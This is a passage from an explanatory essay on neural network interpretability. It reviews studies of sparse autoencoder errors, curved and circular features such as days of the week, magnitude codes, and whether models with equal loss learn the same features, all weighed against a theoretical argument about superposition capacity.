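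Engels and colleagues also tested the split on data with a known answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, removed some dictionary entries, and added noise either to the activations or to the SAE's output. The estimate of the dense component, the part that no sparse dictionary can capture, correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations. The estimate of the SAE's own errors correlated at 0.90 with the noise in its output. However, the method gave the wrong answer on sums of random vectors, even without noise. It therefore relies on some property of the directions that SAEs learn, and nobody knows whether the undiscovered features have this property.

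Engels and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a search that chooses the active entries separately for each vector. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. This makes it less clear that the SAE causes the nonlinear error. If it does, the cause is more likely to be the dictionary or the limit on active entries than a weak encoder. Adding the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions about as much as the error's size would suggest, so it is not irrelevant noise.

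The extrapolated error curve also levels off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain with a dictionary of any size. This is the best sign of a dense component, but it comes from extending two fitted curves beyond the largest SAE. Even if there is a dense component, it would not resolve Katta's contradiction, because it would take up space and leave fewer dimensions for sparse features in both of Katta's models.

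In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which was taken as evidence that the errors are special. In later work, which Engels and colleagues cite, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. The errors were harmful because they resembled real variation in the activations, to which models are more sensitive.

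A good score also does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. The survey by Shi and colleagues mentions a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues forced SAE directions to stay close to their random starting points. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Why some layers are harder than others

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted one at every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public SAEs. The error fell faster with dictionary size at some layers than at others, and the shape of the activations predicted this variation better than the layer's depth alone. The most important properties were intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally) and curvature (how far they depart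 from a flat surface).

Researchers trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces to separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew, while curvature determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary. They argue that some error remains because a few flat directions cannot exactly follow a curved surface.

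The results on artificial surfaces are clearer than those on Gemma. A vector with 50 active features of varying strength can vary locally in 50 independent ways, even if every feature has a single fixed direction. Layers with more active features therefore have a higher intrinsic dimension, and an SAE with a fixed number of active entries would do worse on them. This would produce the same relationship between intrinsic dimension and error without any curved features. Most layers also had SAEs of only two sizes in common, which is too few to estimate a floor. Zaher and colleagues could estimate floors at only six layers, where the floors followed the order they had predicted.

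### Curved features that absorb entries

Some features may have values that form a curve or surface instead of a line. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds. The simplest example is a circle, like the path of a clock's hour hand. Two directions are enough to span the circle's plane, but an SAE can also cover the circle with many entries, each active on a short arc. In their experiments, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries covered a circle increasingly finely, and the training loss kept falling slightly. This can be a problem because an entry that refines a common circle is unavailable for a rare feature.

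They adapted a model by Ari Brill to find out when this happens. Suppose that giving m_i entries to feature i leaves an error of m_i^−β whenever the feature is active. The SAE then has to minimize

p_1m_1^−β + p_2m_2^−β + …

with m entries in total. At the minimum, moving an entry from one feature to another brings no gain, so p_i·m_i^−(1+β) is the same for every feature. Since p_i is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), it follows that

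m_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ 1/i^((1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is larger than α, the last exponent is below 1. The sum of these shares grows without limit as rarer features are included, so no small group of features can take up most of the dictionary, and the number of features found grows in proportion to m. If β is smaller than α, the sum converges, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets. The rarest feature found receives a single entry, so the number of features found grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large increases the number of features found only about fivefold.

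A single curved feature can take up most of an SAE's entries. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million entries and α = 0.5, in which only the most common feature was curved. When β was much smaller than α, the SAE found about 3 million features. A short calculation gives the same answer. With m_1 entries already on the curved feature, adding another reduces the loss by β/m_1^(1+β), while using it for a new feature of rank i reduces the loss by 1/i^1.5. The curved feature keeps gaining entries as long as the first reduction is larger. With β = 0.05, the two are equal when about 97 million entries cover the curved feature and 2.9 million other features have one each.

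In both cases the error falls as a smooth power law, with m^−α when the SAE mainly adds features and m^−β when it mainly covers surfaces more finely. The reducible part of the error in GPT-4, which falls as m^−0.22 with 128 active entries, could in principle come from either process. The number of dictionary entries therefore doesn't tell us the number of features, and it can't serve as the unknown number F in Katta's argument.

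The evidence from Michaud and colleagues leans against real SAEs having this problem, but does not settle the question. SAEs trained on hollow spheres could use more than 10,000 entries, with β around 0.05 for spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. When the distance from the centre also varied, as it does when a feature can be strong or weak, the SAE used one entry for each end of each axis, and the error stopped falling after about two entries per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. Entries that cover the same small surface should also point in similar directions, but they found few pairs of nearly identical directions in SAEs for Gemma 2.

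Correcting their estimate of α strengthens this conclusion. In two SAEs for Gemma 2, entry frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They infer that α is between 0.5 and 0.7 if each entry corresponds to one feature. But the exponent in their own formula is −(1 + α), so α would be between −0.43 and −0.26, and no positive β is smaller than a negative α. The measurement covers only ranks from 100 to 10,000, and entries that share a surface would distort it, so this is only weak evidence.

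### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. A point on a circle can always be described by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, so counting dimensions is not enough to show that a feature can't be split into simpler ones. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like different breeds of dog.

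"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for features that need more than one dimension by grouping sparse autoencoder (SAE) entries with similar directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups showed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The three GPT-2 circles were among the 30 groups, out of 1,000, that best fitted the paper's definition of a multidimensional feature, but few of the others were interpretable.

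They then tested whether models use these circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 such questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried other positions in the plane, the angle determined which day the model treated as the starting point.

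This plane therefore contains enough information for the task, but this does not show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 has the circle but gets only 8 of the 49 questions right. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues found that Llama can represent such concepts on a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

If the circle is a single two-dimensional feature, it contradicts the idea that every feature is one direction with one value. It does not contradict the idea that features add up. Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis,

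h = V_1f_1 + V_2f_2 + …,

in which each f_i is a short list of numbers and each V_i is a matrix that places it in its own small subspace. The subspaces are nearly perpendicular to one another, and there are still many more features than dimensions. Chris Olah and others had replied to an early version of the paper that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear in this sense. Engels and colleagues agree, and added "one-dimensionally" to their claim.

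### Seven states instead of a continuous circle

The weekday circle may not require this revision. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the circle consists of seven separate states.

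Researchers moved the activation in equal steps around the circle of days of the week at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers and the output. These changed little near each day but abruptly between days. The researchers also reproduced the shifts for early and late times, but these were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

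An intervention showed that the shifts carry no usable information about time. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the circle.

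Prompts that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. The activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one day and moved inwards as the prompt became less certain. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clear clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted a shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike. This shift accounted for most of the wide scatter in the original activations.

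If each day of the week has a fixed direction and a length that reflects confidence, it is an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Seven such features can share a plane if only one is active at a time, much as five features formed a pentagon in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Neighbouring directions on a regular heptagon have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a probe along one day's direction reads 1 for that day and at most 0.62 for any other. A threshold of 0.8 separates them. Seven points on a circle can meet the definition of irreducibility whether they represent one circular variable or seven features in superposition. On this interpretation, the circle contradicts only the part of the superposition hypothesis that requires nearly perpendicular directions.

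Gupta and colleagues caution that some, but not all, of the jumps in sensitivity come from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves. They also note that days of the week are discrete, so features for continuous properties such as colour could behave differently.

Chance would rarely put seven separate features in calendar order, but correlations in the data can. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prieto and colleagues for this result, and a small calculation illustrates it. Suppose that seven features measure how relevant each day is to a text, that each has variance 1, and that only neighbouring days correlate, with a coefficient of 0.5. The covariance matrix of such a cycle has the eigenvalues 1 + cos(2πj/7) for j from 0 to 6. The largest, 2, belongs to the average of all seven days. The next two are both 1.62, and their eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine wave that go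 once around the week. A linear compression into three dimensions keeps these three components, and so gives day i the direction

(constant, cos(2πi/7), sin(2πi/7)).

The days then lie on a circle in calendar order, although the data contain no circular variable. The compression keeps 75% of the variance. If the seven features were uncorrelated and had equal variance, three dimensions could keep at most 3/7, or 43%. Correlated features can therefore share dimensions more efficiently than the bounds for independent features imply, which is another reason to be cautious about applying those bounds to Katta's models.

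### Codes that use magnitude

Non-linear features would be a more serious problem for the hypothesis. In 2024 Csordás and colleagues reported that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, store sequences in layers of different magnitude, like an onion. Engels, Smith and Tegmark describe the result as a non-linear feature that does not lie in any low-dimensional linear subspace.

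A simplified example shows what is different about such codes. Suppose a network must remember two words in order, and stores the first at full strength and the second at a tenth of it:

h = w_first + 0.1·w_second.

A linear probe for "the second word is cat" must score "dog, cat" above "dog, dog", which requires giving more weight to the direction of "cat" than to that of "dog". It must also score "dog, cat" above "cat, dog", which requires the opposite, so no linear probe can do both. A decoder can still recover both words by identifying the stronger one, subtracting it and then reading the other. An SAE with one entry for each word would reconstruct h perfectly but would not have separate entries for "first word" and "second word", so its entries would not be the network's features despite the low error.

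Networks that use magnitude in this way contradict both the original superposition hypothesis and the version with multi-dimensional features, if those hypotheses are meant to cover all neural networks. They are compatible with the weaker claim that many features are directions. Csordás and colleagues studied small networks trained on synthetic tasks, so their result is not evidence that large language models use magnitude this way.

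Magnitude codes increase capacity because several features can share a direction. But the number of levels per direction depends on how precisely the network can distinguish magnitudes, not on the width of the layer. If each direction could carry two features instead of one, the capacity of both of Katta's models would double, and the wide model would still have half the capacity of the narrow one.

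## Whether models with equal loss learn the same features

Under Katta's argument, one can keep superposition as a complete theory by giving up feature universality. The idea comes from *Zoom In* (2020), where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They offered this as one of three speculative claims, and their examples came from image networks. Katta's version covers only models with the same data and performance, but it is much stronger because it requires identical features.

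Two models could also have largely overlapping features, or merely similar geometry, meaning that they place the same inputs close together. Similar geometry is the easiest to demonstrate but the least useful for Katta's argument.

### How different the features would have to be

Katta uses universality only to establish that B has as many features as A, with the same activation probabilities. B's layers would be just as crowded if its features were entirely different from A's but equally numerous and common. The contradiction is avoided only if B represents less than A, and how much less depends on which features it lacks.

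If Katta's other premises hold, A's layers are full and each feature occupies one layer. B's layers would then need to be four times as wide as A's to hold the same features. They are only twice as wide, so B must be missing enough of those features to halve the required width. As a rough illustration, take the required width to be k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active. Suppose that one of B's layers would have to hold a million features, with ten active on average and frequencies proportional to 1/rank.

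| Features that B lacks | Share of features lacking | Share of feature activity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 50% | 50% |
| The rarest | 98% | 73% |
| The most common | 0.1% | 47% |

The percentage of features that two models share therefore means little unless we also know how common the shared features are. The features B lacks would most plausibly be rare ones. But B would then have to match A's loss while lacking nearly all the rare features, which together make up more than a quarter of all feature activity.

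### Similar geometry

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, converge on a shared representation as they grow. They gave 1,024 pictures to image models and the captions to language models, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found that 13.5% of neighbours matched for one such pair of models, compared with about 1% by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.8%. They conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but organize the details differently.

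Language models match each other much more closely. Koepke and colleagues gave six of them photograph captions and, for each model, ranked the distances between captions from the same category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 between models.

Some similarity scores are hard to interpret when models differ in width or depth. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations can look more similar if they are wider, and that searching more pairs of layers for the best match inflates the score further. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares two models' tables of similarities between inputs and equals 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale. A short calculation gives a CKA of about 0.68 on 1,024 inputs for two independent sets of random vectors with widths of 1,600 and 3,200. The paper also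 measures how strongly a language model's ability correlates with its similarity to image models. Correcting for chance lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by CKA, but left it near 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many of an input's nearest neighbours the two models share.

Two models can have a high CKA without sharing most of their features, even when none of the similarity is due to chance. Suppose one model has 1,000 uncorrelated features, each in its own dimension, with variances proportional to 1/rank, and a second model has only the 100 most common of these. The CKA between them is still 0.997, because CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance.

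### Matching neurons and features

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated neuron activations over 100 million tokens across existing models that differed only in their random seed. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts in the other models. This is strong evidence that the models learned different neurons, but only weak evidence that they learned different features, because each model could spread the same feature over different neurons.

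Modular addition had seemed to show that equally good models can also differ in method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that some networks place the two numbers on a circle and add their angles, while others average the two points and use the position of the midpoint. McCracken and colleagues regard such solutions as versions of one algorithm, but the intermediate quantities differ. Both kinds of network start from the same features, the positions of the numbers on circles, so the features they learn partly overlap.

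*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared features in language models by taking existing SAEs for each model and pairing the dictionary entries whose activations correlated best. It reported substantial similarity between models. But *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method finds partners for only a minority of entries.

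The SAEs themselves may cause much of the mismatch. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from the same model, changing only the random seed. When the SAEs had 131,000 dictionary entries and were trained on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds. Two models with identical features could therefore seem to share only 30% of them. Low overlap between models is evidence of a real difference only if it is clearly below the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model.

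The unstable entries seem to matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each entry was to reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. Stable entries carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The unstable entries' individual directions varied between seeds, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space, so different seeds may divide up the same information differently.

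Dictionary size causes a similar ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) shows that a larger SAE adds features that a smaller one missed, but may also replace broad features with narrower, composite ones to keep fewer entries active, as the LessWrong reader of Katta's argument suggested. If researchers choose a larger dictionary for the wider model, they may find features there that seem to be missing from the narrower model, even if both models represent the same things.

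### One dictionary for several models

Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for four models, so they didn't have to match separate ones. The models have about a billion parameters each and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and its own direction for every entry, but an entry is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Of each model's 128 most active entries for the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

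Training encouraged this agreement, since each model's entries also had to help reconstruct the other models' activations. The result shows that four quite different models can use a common dictionary with little loss, but not that they would divide up their activations in the same way without this requirement. Entries were also less consistent across models in what they do than in when they are active. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for scores of how entries relate to the input and 0.48 for scores of how they affect the output.

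Ognev and colleagues then kept the shared entries fixed and attached new models. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which came out after they had trained the dictionary, reconstruction was as good as with the model's own SAE. This alone proves little, because each new model gets its own encoder and decoder, which amount to a new SAE. Tests that held out one of the four original models are more informative. The entries' activations in the held-out model correlated with those in the other three as strongly as if all four had trained together. However, the held-out model's encoder had learned partly from the entries that the other models selected.

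Crosscoders can also learn a single dictionary for two models and then sort its entries into shared and model-specific ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Both models had five layers, used the same number of parameters per token and were trained on the same billion tokens. The crosscoder found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 only in the ordinary model and 910 only in the mixture-of-experts model. By these counts, the ordinary model shared 85% of its features and the mixture-of-experts model 95%.

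These percentages are probably too high, because standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026). One reason may be that the number of active entries is limited, and one shared entry takes up less of that limit than two separate entries. Chaudhari and colleagues tried to correct for the bias by reserving some entries for shared features. Many of the other supposedly shared entries still pointed in unrelated directions in the two models, but this is a weak objection to counting them as shared, because separately trained models have no common coordinates. Chaudhari and colleagues also do not report either model's loss, which is a more serious limitation for testing Katta's premise.

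*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that the intermediate layers of Llama 1B represent numbers with a few sine waves, while those of OLMo 7B and Phi 15B use more. If each wave counts as a feature, models can also differ in the number of features F they use to represent the same information.

### Models of different shape

Katta's argument requires comparing the features of two transformers that have the same size, data and loss but different shapes. No published study seems to have done this. The closest experiments compare small image networks matched for accuracy rather than loss.

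Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained networks with roughly the same number of parameters but different shapes, from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 layers of 250. All the shapes learned about equally well to tell how far an image of a handwritten digit had shifted sideways. Gilboa and Gur-Ari then retrained only the last layer to recognize the digit. The wider networks did much better at this, so they had kept more information that the original task did not require.

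The networks therefore performed equally well without holding the same information. But the wider networks held more, while Katta's model B, the wider model, needs to hold less. The widest network also had only 2,000 hidden neurons in total, against 5,000 in the narrowest, so the total number of neurons was a poor guide to what the last hidden layer held. Part of the effect arises because the images have 784 pixels, and narrower layers may lose information that wider ones can pass on. Gilboa and Gur-Ari acknowledge this, and note that accuracy kept rising above a width of 784, though more slowly. Such differences may also be smaller in language models, since predicting every next token requires much more information than detecting a shift.

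In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared image classifiers with shapes very close to those of A and B. They trained 200 with 62 layers and 200 with 14 layers that were twice as wide. Leaving out the first and last layers, the wide networks had a fifth as many layers, and therefore about 80% as many parameters if these grow with the square of the width. The average accuracies were 94.09% and 94.08%. The two groups still tended to make different mistakes, and they differed much more than two groups of the same shape did. The networks had evidently not learned exactly the same function, so they probably did not have exactly the same features.

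Their internal representations may still have been broadly similar. Nguyen and colleagues used CKA to compare wide and deep networks of similar accuracy and found that layers at the same relative depth generally matched, so the middle of one network resembled the middle of the other. The main exception was a long run of similar layers in the larger networks, where a single component accounted for most of the variation. This component differed even between networks of the same shape with different random seeds, so a difference in shape is not needed to explain the mismatch.

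If the match at equal relative depth also holds for individual features, they last for about the same fraction of the layers in both shapes, and the wider model is less crowded. CKA is too coarse to establish this, but it provides more direct evidence than comparisons between models of different sizes.

Fahim and Karim's experiments include two language models with 944 million parameters each that would suit a proper test. One is twice as wide as the other and has a quarter as many layers, but their losses are nearly the same. Researchers would need to train several copies of each shape and check whether features overlap less between shapes than between copies of the same shape. They would also need to weight features by how often they are active, because an unweighted count could miss the few common features that take up much of the space or exaggerate the importance of many rare ones.

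Katta's requirement that the models learn identical features is probably false for real models. Dropping this requirement does not resolve the contradiction, because B would also have to represent substantially less than A, and none of these studies suggests that wider models represent less. The argument would still work if the models shared a substantial set of features that accounted for most feature activity, and if A's layers were full. The shared dictionaries make such overlap plausible for language models, but nobody has tested it in models with different shapes and the same loss.
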